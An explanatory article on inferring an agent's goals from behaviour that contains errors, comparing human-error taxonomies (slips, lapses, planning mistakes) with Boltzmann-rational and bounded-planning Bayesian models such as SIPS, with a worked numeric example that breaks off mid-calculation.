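# Distinguishing slips, lapses and planning mistakes when inferring an agent's goal

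## Kinds of human error and how observers infer goals

Goal inference is working out what an agent wants from what it does. People do it all the time, and psychologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of how they do it. Most of these models assume that agents tend to act in ways that serve their goals, so behaviour is evidence about goals. Errors weaken that evidence because someone who does the wrong thing may want something the observer did not expect, or may want the expected thing and have made a mistake in pursuing it.

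Suppose a woman leaves for work one morning and her house keys stay on the hook by the door. A neighbour who notices can explain this in several ways. She may have reached for the house keys and picked up the car keys hanging beside them. That would be a slip, an action that differs from the one her plan called for. She may have meant to take the keys and forgotten when the phone rang, which is a lapse: a failure of memory in which an intended step, or the intention itself, drops out. Or she planned the morning only as far as the bus stop and never considered how she would get back in. Psychologists call this a mistake, and "planning mistake" is the clearer name, since some authors use "mistake" for errors of every kind. The plan was faulty and she carried it out exactly as intended. Then again, perhaps nothing went wrong. Her sister is staying at the house and needs the keys, so she left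 them on purpose, and the neighbour was wrong about her goal. (A false belief would also do it. If she thinks the spare set is in her bag, a sensible plan will still leave her on the doorstep.)

To decide whether to call after her, the neighbour only needs to know whether the woman left without her keys by mistake or on purpose. Predicting what she will do next also requires knowing what kind of mistake she made. If she forgot her keys, she may turn round as soon as she remembers them, but if she never thought about the lock, she had no plan to take them that she could later remember.

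### Two classifications of error

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, worked from roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He explained them with schemas, organised units of memory that can each run a piece of behaviour. In his account, an intention is a high-level schema that activates lower-level schemas for the parts of the action. Each lower-level schema runs only when the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough. His example is a drive to the fish store along a road that is almost the same as the road home. The driver needs one extra schema for the turn-off. If that schema is too weakly active at the turn, the driver continues the familiar routine and arrives home without any fish.

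Norman divides slips into three classes, according to whether the error occurs in forming the intention, activating the schemas or triggering them. An error of the first kind is throwing a soiled shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, because the description guiding the act was too loose to distinguish two similarly shaped containers. For faulty activation, Norman borrows William James's case of an absent-minded person who goes to the bedroom to dress for dinner but undresses and gets into bed, because the bedtime habit has captured the sequence. In an example of faulty triggering, a runner who was counting steps while preparing to greet a woman on the path replied "Thirty-three" to her "Good morning."

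Norman deliberately left out errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems, so his scheme does not cover planning mistakes. He also warned that most slips have several causes. For example, one person picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman allows that the person could have misread the situation or that a strong habit could have taken over.

James Reason, the psychologist whose collections supplied some of Norman's examples, classifies a wider range of errors in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. Behaviour without a prior intention to act is involuntary and does not count as an error. If intended actions did not go as planned, the person made a slip or a lapse, and the fault lies in executing or storing the plan. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the desired outcome, the plan was probably inadequate, which Reason calls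 a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake.

Norman classes forgetting an intention as a slip, under loss of activation, whereas Reason classes it as a lapse. They also treat the choice of goal differently. Reason's 1990 definition of mistakes, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces, includes failures of judgement in the "selection of an objective" as well as in the choice of means, while Norman sets both aside. This disagreement is awkward for goal inference because a person who has chosen an objective badly still has that objective, at least for the moment, and an observer who infers it is correct.

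Misperception fits neither scheme well. Reason describes train drivers who see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that spot, and he classifies this with slips and lapses. But the driver's actions went as planned, so under a literal reading of the second question, the case moves on to the third and counts as a mistake. It is probably better to call it a false belief and keep it separate from slips, lapses and mistakes.

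Both schemes start from the intention, which is a more serious difficulty for an observer. Norman analysed only slips that the person or an onlooker had written down immediately afterwards, and he tried to get a record of what the person had been thinking, although some of the older collections he drew on lacked this. Answering Reason's questions also requires knowing the plan, because one of them is whether the actions went as planned. The neighbour at the window doesn't know the plan, and neither does a pharmacist reading a prescription. A tenfold overdose looks the same to the pharmacist whether the physician's pen slipped or the physician used a bad formula.

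Omissions are the hardest case. Reason distinguishes four stages of carrying out an action, and a missing step can originate at any of them. The woman may never have included the keys in her plan, or she may have forgotten her intention to take them. She may have skipped the step while doing the rest, or failed to notice its absence when she checked herself at the door. In all four cases, the keys are on the hook and she is outside. *What do family physicians consider an error?* points to the same problem in summarising Reason's usage, where slips concern observable actions and lapses are more internal. Norman adds that when a person forgets both the action and the intention, little signals the error to anyone.

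### Bayes' rule for goals and inverse planning

An observer who cannot see the intention has to reason backwards to it, and probability theory has a standard rule for this kind of reasoning. Applied to goals, Bayes' rule is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the prior, the observer's belief in a goal before seeing anything. The term before it is the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did. Their product, rescaled so that the figures for all candidate goals add up to one, is the posterior, or the belief after the evidence. (The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to" and stands in for the rescaling.)

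Error affects goal inference only through the likelihood, the probability of an action given a goal. If people who wanted their keys never left without them, seeing the keys still on the hook would prove that the woman did not want hers. Because people do forget, the keys on the hook are much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on how often people forget. *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses*, an eight-day diary study of 2,018 adults, found that participants reported memory lapses on about 40% of days, although forgetting to do something was less common than failing to recall something. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, like the undressing diner's. These figures need some caution. Norman declined to give percentages for his own collection because observers record errors selectively, and diaries miss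 errors that nobody notices.

Tallies of this kind cannot supply a likelihood for every possible action in every possible place. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, instead derived the likelihoods from a model of planning. A planner produces actions from a goal, much as computer graphics produces an image from a scene. An observer can work back from the actions to the goal, as vision works back from the image to the scene, by asking which goal would make a planning agent act this way. Baker and colleagues called this inverse planning. Its great advantage is that it carries over to new surroundings. An observer who knows the layout of a maze can work out how an agent would head for each possible goal without having watched anyone walk through it.

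Baker and colleagues modeled the agent's situation as a Markov decision problem, a standard description that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the outcomes and penalties of those actions. In their mazes, the agent receives a small penalty for every move, proportional to its length, until it reaches the goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The observer computes how good each move is for each candidate goal, converts those values into action probabilities, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal. Baker and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows the whole maze, which rules out false beliefs. They left false beliefs to a more general and much more demanding version of the model.

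### The Boltzmann model

The step from values to probabilities needs a rule, because real agents do not always make the best move. An earlier paper, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, writes the rule out in full. In slightly simplified notation it is

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, action)).

Here Q is the expected value, given the goal, of the state that the action leads to, minus the cost of the action. This is the Boltzmann model, in which the agent knows the value of every action and usually picks a good one. A single number, β, sets how reliably it does so. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. When one action is better than another by one unit of value, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 5.

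*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives two good reasons for choosing this formula. The formula produces the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond certain constraints implied by the observed behaviour. It also follows from assuming that an agent has to spend energy to find out which option is best. The formula is easy to compute with, and inverse planning models that used it closely matched adults' judgements about agents in simple mazes. But it runs into trouble when the agent's behaviour contains an error of any size.

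Both papers open with the puzzle of a woman walking down the street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. The earlier paper's possible explanations include that she realised she was going the wrong way and that she remembered something she had left behind. Both involve an error. The simplest model in the 2009 paper gives the agent one fixed goal, so it can explain her turn only as the noisy behaviour of an agent with a low β. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely. Their two richer models add goals that can change along the way and goals with an intermediate errand. These explain many detours well, but they expand the set of goals without changing how error is treated, so a woman who goes back for something she forgot is interpreted as having changed her mind.

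The reason is that the formula treats the probabilities of successive actions as independent once the goal, the current state and the surroundings are fixed, as Baker and colleagues state in the earlier paper. The likelihood of a whole walk is therefore the product of one factor per step, so each mistaken step in a long error lowers it further.

Suppose the woman wants her keys but walks ten steps away from them. Each step away takes one unit of effort and will take another to undo, so it is two units worse than turning back. At β = 1, if her only options are turning back and walking on, she walks on with a probability of about 0.12. The probability of ten such steps in a row is about 1 in 1.7 billion. An observer with only the Boltzmann model would therefore conclude, on almost any prior, that she does not want her keys. But suppose she forgets her keys one morning in a hundred and otherwise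 walks straight to where she is going. Once she has forgotten them, every further step is correct under her remaining plan, so the probability of the whole walk is 1 in 100. Lowering β to 0.1 in the Boltzmann model raises the probability of the walk to about 1 in 2,900, but an agent that noisy would step away from its goal nearly half the time, which people walking to the bus do not do.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) use a similar case in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, which presents a model with separate errors in goals, plans and actions. They suggest that someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys has probably just made a false step, whereas someone who gets as far as the bus stop more likely had a bad plan. They also identify a second limitation of the Boltzmann model. Its agent works out the value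 of every state before it moves, so it cannot fail to think ahead. In their earlier paper, Baker and colleagues describe the noise as an allowance for "suboptimal planning", among other things, but the noise enters only after the agent has planned perfectly. The agent therefore knows exactly what to do and occasionally does something else, which is close to a slip and very different from a planning mistake.

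The same difficulty arises over longer periods when people repeat an error from day to day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the goal is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. If the observer can revise the goal, the four walks become evidence that the person likes route A. Laidlaw and Dragan instead model the person as choosing a whole policy, meaning a rule that covers every situation, with better policies more probable than worse ones. Past behaviour then predicts future behaviour. This approach would capture a habit, but it does not distinguish a habit from a false belief about which route is shorter, since both produce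 the same four walks.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a more modest repair, replacing the constant β with one that varies from state to state. An agent can then err more often in difficult states, but each error is still independent of the last. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of investors in financial markets, divides departures from the best choice into random errors and systematic biases, and uses the Boltzmann model to illustrate how random errors arise. A lapse does not fit easily into either category, because its onset may well be random but everything the person does afterwards is orderly.

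None of this proves that an observer needs Norman's or Reason's categories. A model with a single noise term is simpler and may be good enough. That depends partly on a mathematical question, which is whether the type of error changes the goal an ideal observer should infer, or whether slips, lapses and planning mistakes all make the evidence less reliable to about the same degree. It also depends on whether human observers track the type of error they are watching, which has to be tested by experiment. They might not, even if the distinctions matter a great deal to an ideal observer.

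## A model with separate errors in goals, plans and actions

The Boltzmann model attributes all of an agent's errors to the moment of acting. In Alanqary and colleagues' model, an agent can confuse its goal, plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly. Given a goal, the model generates a sequence of actions, including errors. An observer can run it for each candidate goal and compare the results with what the agent did.

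The model has six parts. In lightly tidied notation, with g for a goal, p for a plan, a for an action, s for the state of the world, o for what the observer sees and t for the time step, they are:

- Goal prior: g₀ ~ P(g₀)
- Goal transition: gₜ ~ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀)
- Plan update: pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁)
- Action selection: aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ₋₁, pₜ)
- State transition: sₜ ~ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ)
- Observation: oₜ ~ P(oₜ | sₜ)

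(The sign ~ marks a random draw from the distribution on its right.) The goal prior is the prior in Bayes' rule, defined over a fixed list of candidate goals. The state transition describes how the action changes the world, and the observation step allows for an observer who misreads the scene. The agent's own errors all occur in the three parts between the goal prior and the state transition.

Alanqary and colleagues applied the model to two small worlds. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent walks through a maze to reach one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key can be used only once. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

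### Goal confusion

At every step, the agent's goal changes with probability ε_g, either from the original to a corrupted copy or from a corrupted copy back to the original. In Block Words, a corrupted goal is the target word with its letters shuffled, so an agent that wants to spell "pear" may spend a while building "paer". The goals in the maze are too simple to confuse, so Alanqary and colleagues left goal errors out of that domain.

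At each step, the agent is as likely to become confused if it has the right goal as it is to recover if it has the wrong one, because the model uses the same probability for both. The best-fitting value in Block Words was 0.2, which means a confusion lasts five steps on average, and an agent that started with the right goal has a 46% chance of holding the wrong one five steps later. That seems far too high for people spelling four-letter words. The effect on the agent's actions is smaller than one might expect, because the goal only matters when the agent plans. A confusion that starts and ends while the agent is following an existing plan doesn't change what it does. Likewise, an agent that recovers the right goal halfway through spelling "paer" continues the misspelling until its plan runs out.

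This value, like the others below, comes from fitting the model to the judgements of people who watched the agents. It reflects the errors observers seem to expect, and is weak evidence of how often anyone makes them.

### Planning mistakes

The planning part comes from an earlier paper by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent plans a little way ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then plans again. Each bout of planning starts with a budget η, the number of states the agent may examine before it has to act. The budget is random:

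η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q), so that P(η = k) = C(k + r − 1, k) × (1 − q)^r × q^k.

The planner behaves as if it tossed a biased coin after each state. With probability q it continues, otherwise it counts a failure, and it stops at the r-th failure. The average budget is rq/(1 − q), which is 38 states for the values in the 2020 paper (r = 2, q = 0.95) and 18 for the values that fitted best in both of Alanqary and colleagues' worlds (r = 2, q = 0.9). The most likely budget would be zero if r were 1, but with r = 2 the distribution rises to a peak and then tails off. When q is 0.9, the peak is at eight or nine states, about one search in seven stops within five states, and about one in fourteen reaches forty. This shape reflects an assumption that people rarely make very short plans, which are no use, or very long ones, which are a lot of work.

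Within its budget the agent runs a noisy version of A* search, a standard planning method. Ordinary A* keeps a list of states it could examine next and always takes the one with the lowest score

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g),

where c(s) is the cost of getting to state s and h(s, g) is an estimate of the cost still to go. The noisy version chooses at random, favouring low scores:

P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ).

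This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to choosing which state to examine next instead of which action to take. At γ = 0.5, the best-fitting value in the maze, the agent examines a state that looks one step worse than another about 0.14 times as often. At γ = 0.02, the value for Block Words, it practically never examines the worse state. When the search reaches the goal or the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it examined.

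A small search budget causes planning mistakes when the estimate h is misleading. If h were always right and the noise low, even a five-state search would start in the right direction. In the maze, h is the walking distance to a gem and doesn't account for locked doors, so a gem behind two doors looks close. An agent that searches far enough will find that it needs a second key. One that stops early may use its only key on the first door and then have no way to reach the gem. In Block Words, the estimate tends not to account for the fact that stacking one block on another puts the lower one out of reach. The search there is nearly noiseless, so most of the planning mistakes must come from this flaw in the estimate.

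The agent searches for a new plan only when its current plan has run out or the world is in a state the plan does not cover. Otherwise, it carries the whole plan over unchanged to the next step.

### Slips

With probability ε_a, the agent takes an action other than the planned one, chosen uniformly from the other available actions. The best-fitting rate was 0.05 in both worlds. A slip usually leaves the world in a state the plan does not cover, so the agent replans immediately. The model can therefore represent a person who takes one wrong step out of the house and turns back. A slip can also lead to a planning mistake, because the agent draws a new search budget when it replans, and that budget may be small.

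Norman's slips are much less random than a uniform rule implies. In his examples, the shirt goes into a container that resembles the laundry basket, and the driver follows the familiar road home. Under a uniform rule, an agent that misses the intended block is as likely to pick up a block at the far end of the table as the neighbouring one. Alanqary and colleagues seem to have had more human slips in mind when they designed their Block Words sequences, since in some of them the agent picks up the neighbouring block.

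### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

To apply Bayes' rule exactly, an observer would have to add up the probabilities of every budget, search, confusion and slip that could have led to the observed behaviour, and there are far too many to do this. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), an algorithm by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, approximates the sum with a particle filter, which keeps a population of guesses and revises it as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, includes a goal, the plans the agent has made so far and the actions it has taken.

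1. Sample. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, with an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. Extend. Move each particle forward one step. If its plan covers the present moment, follow it; if not, draw a budget and search for more plan. Then work out the state that results.
3. Weight. Compare that state with the observation and multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation given the state.
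4. Resample. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new population in proportion to the weights, so that copies of good guesses replace poor ones.

At any moment, the posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total particle weight on particles with that goal. Each particle also contains the agent's hypothesized plans and actions, so the same particles could in principle give the probability that the agent has just slipped or planned badly.

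The weighting heavily penalises particles that don't match the observations. In the maze, the observation noise has a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a particle whose agent is one square away from the real one keeps about 1/3,000 of the weight of an exact match. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with a player who puts the block "i" on top of "n" and "k", which suggests "pink", and then puts "t" on top of "p". Hardly any agent spelling "pink" would cover the "p", so particles with that goal lose their weight and disappear at the next resampling.

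SIPS is fast because the observer does only as much planning as the imagined agent. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, Vikash Mansinghka, a co-author of the 2020 paper, says that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do." In the maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states on average and took 0.86 seconds per step. A baseline that tried to compute a full Boltzmann policy for every goal in advance visited 250,000 states and took 154 seconds per step. In a taxi task with only 125 states, SIPS was slower, taking 2.55 seconds against the baseline's 0.16.

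SIPS can also infer a goal that the agent can no longer reach. In one of the 2020 mazes, the agent uses up its key on the first of the doors that guard the blue gem. SIPS identified the blue gem as the goal, because a simulated agent with a small planning budget would do the same thing. The Boltzmann baseline rated the red gem as more likely, even in a version that was given the states on the agent's route in advance, and its estimates stopped changing once no path to any gem remained.

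The 2020 agent always carried out its plans correctly and never confused its goal. Alanqary and colleagues added both kinds of error, which make filtering harder, but kept the same algorithm. If the agent takes one of three possible unplanned actions, a particle has only a 1 in 60 chance of drawing that slip (0.05 divided by 3). Alanqary and colleagues used about 100 particles per goal, so if the particles draw their slips straight from the model, no particle with the true goal will match the agent's action in nearly a fifth of runs. They averaged ten runs, which helps. The 2020 algorithm also has an optional repair step, called rejuvenation, which can swap in a new goal close to the agent's current position or replan from the point where a particle diverged from the observations. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues needed it for badly flawed plans, but left it out of their timed tests because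 it was slow and hard to tune.

A more basic worry, and one of the reviewers' main concerns according to the meta-review on NeurIPS's page for *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020), is that the observer has to know how the agent plans. The paper's robustness tests partly address this. Three quarters of the way through an episode of Block Words, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases when the agent used the estimate h that SIPS assumed, and in 43% when the agent used a much cruder one. On the recorded play of five human volunteers, whose planning method is unknown, the figures were 73% in Block Words and 79% in the maze. The assumption can therefore reduce accuracy, though it did not do much harm with real people in these small worlds.

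### The missing memory component

Set against the kinds of error that psychologists distinguish, the model has one gap.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Parameters | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal transition | The agent pursues a near-copy of its goal | ε_g | Goal confusion |
| Plan update | A short or noisy search follows a misleading estimate | r, q, γ and the choice of h | Planning mistake |
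| Keeping the plan | Nothing; the plan carries over unchanged | None | Lapse |
| Action selection | The agent takes an unplanned action | ε_a | Slip |

The first row fits the psychologists' categories only loosely. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone unsure whether the word is "firey" or "fiery". Someone with the false belief that it is "firey" will spell it that way every time. The model's agent tends to return to the right spelling, so it is closer to someone who knows the word but has briefly confused it.

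The absence of lapses matters more. Suppose the woman who leaves her house keys on the hook had planned to take them. In the model, she takes them 95% of the time. Otherwise she does something else, finds the world in an unexpected state and replans, and the new plan will probably include the keys again. To reach the bus stop without them, she would normally need a plan that never included them. Alanqary and colleagues explain being locked out this way, as an example of planning only a few steps ahead. Their model therefore treats a forgotten key as a planning mistake and predicts that she will turn round when her plan runs out. If she forgot the keys, she will instead turn round when she remembers them, which could be anywhere.

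A lapse component would go between the old plan and the plan update. Let m be what the agent still remembers of its plan:

mₜ ~ P(mₜ | pₜ₋₁), then pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ₋₁, mₜ, gₜ₋₁).

In the simplest version, each remaining step of the plan has a small probability ε_m of dropping out at every moment. A step that lies n moments ahead then survives with probability (1 − ε_m)^n. If ε_m is 0.01, an intention survives 90% of the time over ten moments and 37% over a hundred, so the model would produce more lapses for things the agent has put off. When a step drops out, the agent's expectations must change to match the shortened plan, so that it now expects to see the keys on the hook. Otherwise, seeing them there would trigger replanning and the agent would correct the lapse immediately. The missing step also needs some chance of coming back, as a confused goal does. Forgetting the intention altogether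 belongs one stage earlier, in the goal transition, where "bag and keys" might shrink to "bag".

Something close to this already exists as a generator of errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HelpMeOut*, simulate household tasks as people with cognitive impairments might perform them, such as making instant coffee and never stirring it. Each task consists of subgoals, and the k-th has an activation of

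uₖ = θ_goal × (1 − θ_decay)^k + noise.

If a subgoal's activation is below a threshold, the simulated person skips the whole subgoal and goes on to the next. If it is above, the person may still make another kind of error, such as using a fork instead of a spoon. Wang and colleagues set the parameters to match published error rates, pooling data from people with strokes, brain injuries and dementia. With their decay rate of 0.20, a subgoal has about 41% of the activation of the one four places before it. Omissions make up 5,346 of the 12,746 errors in the resulting data set.

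A goal-inference model cannot use the generator as it is, because the observer in *HelpMeOut* already knows the task and only has to spot what went wrong. Any such model would also have difficulty detecting omissions, because people can often do the parts of a task in more than one order, and a step that has not happened yet may still happen. Wang and colleagues therefore count an omission as observable only when the person declares the task finished. Until then, a particle in which the agent has forgotten to stir the coffee and one in which the agent plans to stir it last can make the same predictions and keep the same weight.

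Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a different sort of forgetting. They note that earlier work, including that of Alanqary and colleagues, lacks a general account of memory. Their agent looks at an object at one end of a T-shaped maze, then must walk to the arm that holds a matching one. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being erased. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives five steps only about 8% of the time, and the agent learns to look for longer before it leaves. With θ = 0.7, it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. After watching the agent for 100 steps, an observer could estimate θ very accurately, using a particle filter that tracked both the forgetting rate and the contents of memory. However, the agents were simulated, and the observer knew their task. The agent also forgets what it saw but never what it meant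 to do. In the terms used for human error, its memory failures give it false or missing beliefs, on which it then acts sensibly.

### False beliefs and other omissions

Alanqary and colleagues assume that the agent and the observer share one model of the world, and every search starts from the world's actual state. Their model therefore can't represent a woman who leaves without her keys because she wrongly thinks the spare keys are in her bag. To include her, the plan update would have to start from her belief about the state, and the model would need a rule for how that belief changes as she looks around. The observer would then have to consider a false belief, as well as a slip or a bad search, as a possible reason she left without her keys. In MIT CSAIL's article on the 2020 work, Tan Zhi-Xuan says the approach might eventually cover mistaken beliefs.

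Alanqary and colleagues list other factors the model could include, such as inconsistent preferences over time and limits on what the agent can do. The model also omits habit, although Norman and Reason both give it a large part in slips. It can't represent a real change of mind, because a goal can only change to a very similar one and back. The error rates are fixed, so an agent that has just slipped twice is no more likely to slip again, unlike a tired person.

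### Later models with fewer error terms

Most of the later work in this line went back to a single noise term. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a formal description of a situation and the agent in it, then infers the agent's mental states with an extended version of SIPS. The extension covers beliefs, rewards and the costs of actions, so it can represent the woman with the imaginary spare keys. Errors in acting come only from a Boltzmann rule. On five versions of Doors, Keys & Gems, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.79 with people's judgements, about as high as the correlation between two halves of the participants. These results are weak evidence that separate error terms are unnecessary, because the five versions varied the rules of the maze, for example by letting a key open several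 doors, and did not set out to vary the player's errors.

Ying, Truong and colleagues make the same choice in a second 2025 model, presented in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, of a treasure hunt where players can pay to watch a better-informed player. People watched slightly longer than the model did. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people may have waited a step or two for confirmation in case the other player's last move was a mistake. The model's noise term already makes some allowance for mistaken moves, so if this is right, people expect either more errors than the model assumes or errors of another kind.

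Robot learning provides a middle course. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer what a person was trying to do from one to three demonstrations, so that a robot can do the same in a new scene. They split the person's behaviour into a strategy π, such as moving a coaster closer before putting a mug on it, and a detailed movement τ that carries it out. Each level has its own Boltzmann rule:

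P(π) ∝ exp(−β_plan × F(π)) and P(τ | π) ∝ q(τ | π) × exp(−β_traj × C(τ)).

C(τ) is the cost of the movement τ, and q(τ | π) is how likely the robot's planner is to propose that movement for strategy π. F(π) is low when a strategy offers many low-cost ways to carry it out. A low β_plan allows for a person who chooses poor strategies, and a low β_traj allows for one who moves clumsily.

The two noise terms resemble planning mistakes and slips, but the model allows these errors only in demonstrations that succeed. It gives a candidate explanation zero likelihood if the demonstration fails to satisfy the goals and constraints in that explanation. Under this model, someone who drops the mug on the floor cannot have been trying to put it on the coaster. This is a reasonable simplification when a competent teacher gives the demonstrations, but it would work poorly for inferring the goals of people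 who fail. The full system raised success rates over comparison methods by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. Those methods also lacked other parts of the system, so the gains do not show how much the two noise terms helped.

There are good reasons to prefer a single error term. The full model for Block Words has five parameters for the agent's errors, while the Boltzmann model has one. Alanqary and colleagues chose among 48 combinations of settings for the full model and six for the Boltzmann model, which gave the full model more chances to fit well. However, they checked that its advantage in matching people's judgements did not depend on a few lucky settings. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) defends the single term as a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic departures from the best action, but concedes that it leaves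 out the errors in Alanqary and colleagues' model.

The other reason is computation. A random search can produce many different plans for the same goal, and the filter needs enough particles to cover them. The 2024 model by Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues keeps a limited planning budget but makes the search deterministic, so each goal leads to one set of action values at each step, and all the randomness comes from a Boltzmann rule. The computation needed for exact inference then grows only in proportion to the number of goals, the budget and the number of steps. This made it feasible to compare up to 807 possible words, whereas Alanqary and colleagues had five. The agent can still be short-sighted, because a limited search may misjudge the action values, but its planning effort can no longer vary from one occasion to another.

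The loss from using a single error term depends partly on whether one kind of error can account for behavior caused by another, and to some extent it can. When Alanqary and colleagues removed goal confusion from the Block Words model and refitted the rest, the best-fitting slip rate rose from 0.05 to 0.20 and the search noise from 0.02 to 0.5. The remaining error terms apparently accounted for some of the misspelled words that goal confusion had explained. This may not matter to an observer who only wants to know which word the agent is spelling. But after the misspelling, an agent that slips on a fifth of its moves should keep making errors at that rate, while one that confused its goal should correct the letters and then work without errors.

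## How each kind of error changes the inferred goal: a worked example

Slips, lapses and planning mistakes weaken the evidence about a goal to different degrees, so an observer may need more than a single error term. A calculation small enough to do by hand illustrates this, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A man steps out of a lift into a corridor, with tea to the left and coffee to the right. A colleague watching him doesn't know which he wants, so gives each a prior of 0.5. At each step the man follows his plan with probability 0.95 and slips, going the other way, with probability 0.05. With probability 0.1 his plan has the directions reversed, so he intends to go left if he wants coffee. This single probability replaces the whole search process in the full model of goals, plans and actions. A false belief about where the coffee is would produce the same steps and the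 same arithmetic, but this example treats the reversal as a planning mistake.

### Length of the detour

The man takes one step to the left. Suppose first that the colleague allows only for slips. A man who wants coffee steps left with probability 0.05 and a man who wants tea does so with probability 0.95, so

P(coffee | left) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05.

He then takes two more steps to the left. Slips are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the probability that he wants coffee becomes 0.05³ / (0.05³ + 0.95³), or about 0.00015. The colleague is now almost certain that he wants tea.

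Now suppose the colleague also allows for a reversed plan. This gives a two-level model, with errors in both plans and actions. A man who wants coffee can step left because he planned correctly and slipped, or because he planned wrongly and did as he intended:

P(left | coffee) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14
P(left | tea) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The priors are equal and the two likelihoods add up to one, so the probability of coffee after one step is 0.14. For three steps, we cube each 0.05 and 0.95 in the calculation, which gives likelihoods of 0.0859 for coffee and 0.7717 for tea. Dividing 0.0859 by their sum gives a probability of 0.10 for coffee.

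| Steps left | Coffee, slips only | Coffee, two-level model | If coffee, probability of a reversed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.102 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.100 | over 0.99 |

In the slips-only model, each further step left is new evidence against coffee, whereas in the two-level model almost all the evidence about the goal comes from the first step. Later steps make the colleague surer that the man means to go left, but he could mean to do so because he wants tea and has planned correctly or because he wants coffee and has planned wrongly. The odds are 9 to 1 in favor of tea because the colleague assumed at the start that one plan in ten is reversed. However many more steps the man takes to the left, the probability of coffee stays at 0.10.

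The last column of the table shows that the extra steps do help distinguish a planning mistake from repeated slips. If he wants coffee, each step to the left is 19 times as likely under a reversed plan as under a correct one, so after n steps the odds that he planned wrongly rather than slipped every time are (0.1/0.9) × 19ⁿ. The odds are about 2 to 1 after one step and more than 700 to 1 after three.

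This supports Alanqary and colleagues, who attribute the walk to the bus stop to a bad plan. They also interpret a single wrong step as a slip, but that holds here only if planning mistakes are rarer than slips. At the rates assumed above, planning mistakes are twice as common as slips, so even one step left is more likely to come from a reversed plan. If only one plan in a hundred were reversed, the probability of a reversed plan, given that the goal is coffee, would be 0.16 after one step left and 0.78 after two.

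*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit on what repeated evidence can prove. A laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay but not Italian clay, and each test is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element during manufacture, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time wherever it was made. As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 0.95 after five tests and then falls back towards 0.5, because a long unbroken run of positives is a sign of contamination. A reversed plan has a milder effect. It makes steps to the left no more regular than a correct plan for tea would, so the probability of coffee levels off but does not rise again. In both cases, a rare error that persists across observations matters far more than a common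 error that occurs independently each time.

### Turning round

After his third step, the man passes a sign showing the way to the tea and the coffee. If his plan is reversed, he notices the sign with probability 0.5 and corrects the plan. He turns round and takes three steps to the right.

The colleague has now seen three steps in each direction. The slips-only model gives them equal weight, so the probability of coffee returns to exactly 0.5, as though the colleague had seen nothing. A fourth step to the right would raise it to 0.95. Neither the order of the steps nor the sign makes a difference in this model.

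In the two-level model the likeliest story with coffee as the goal is that he reversed his plan, walked three steps as intended, noticed the sign and walked three more steps as intended:

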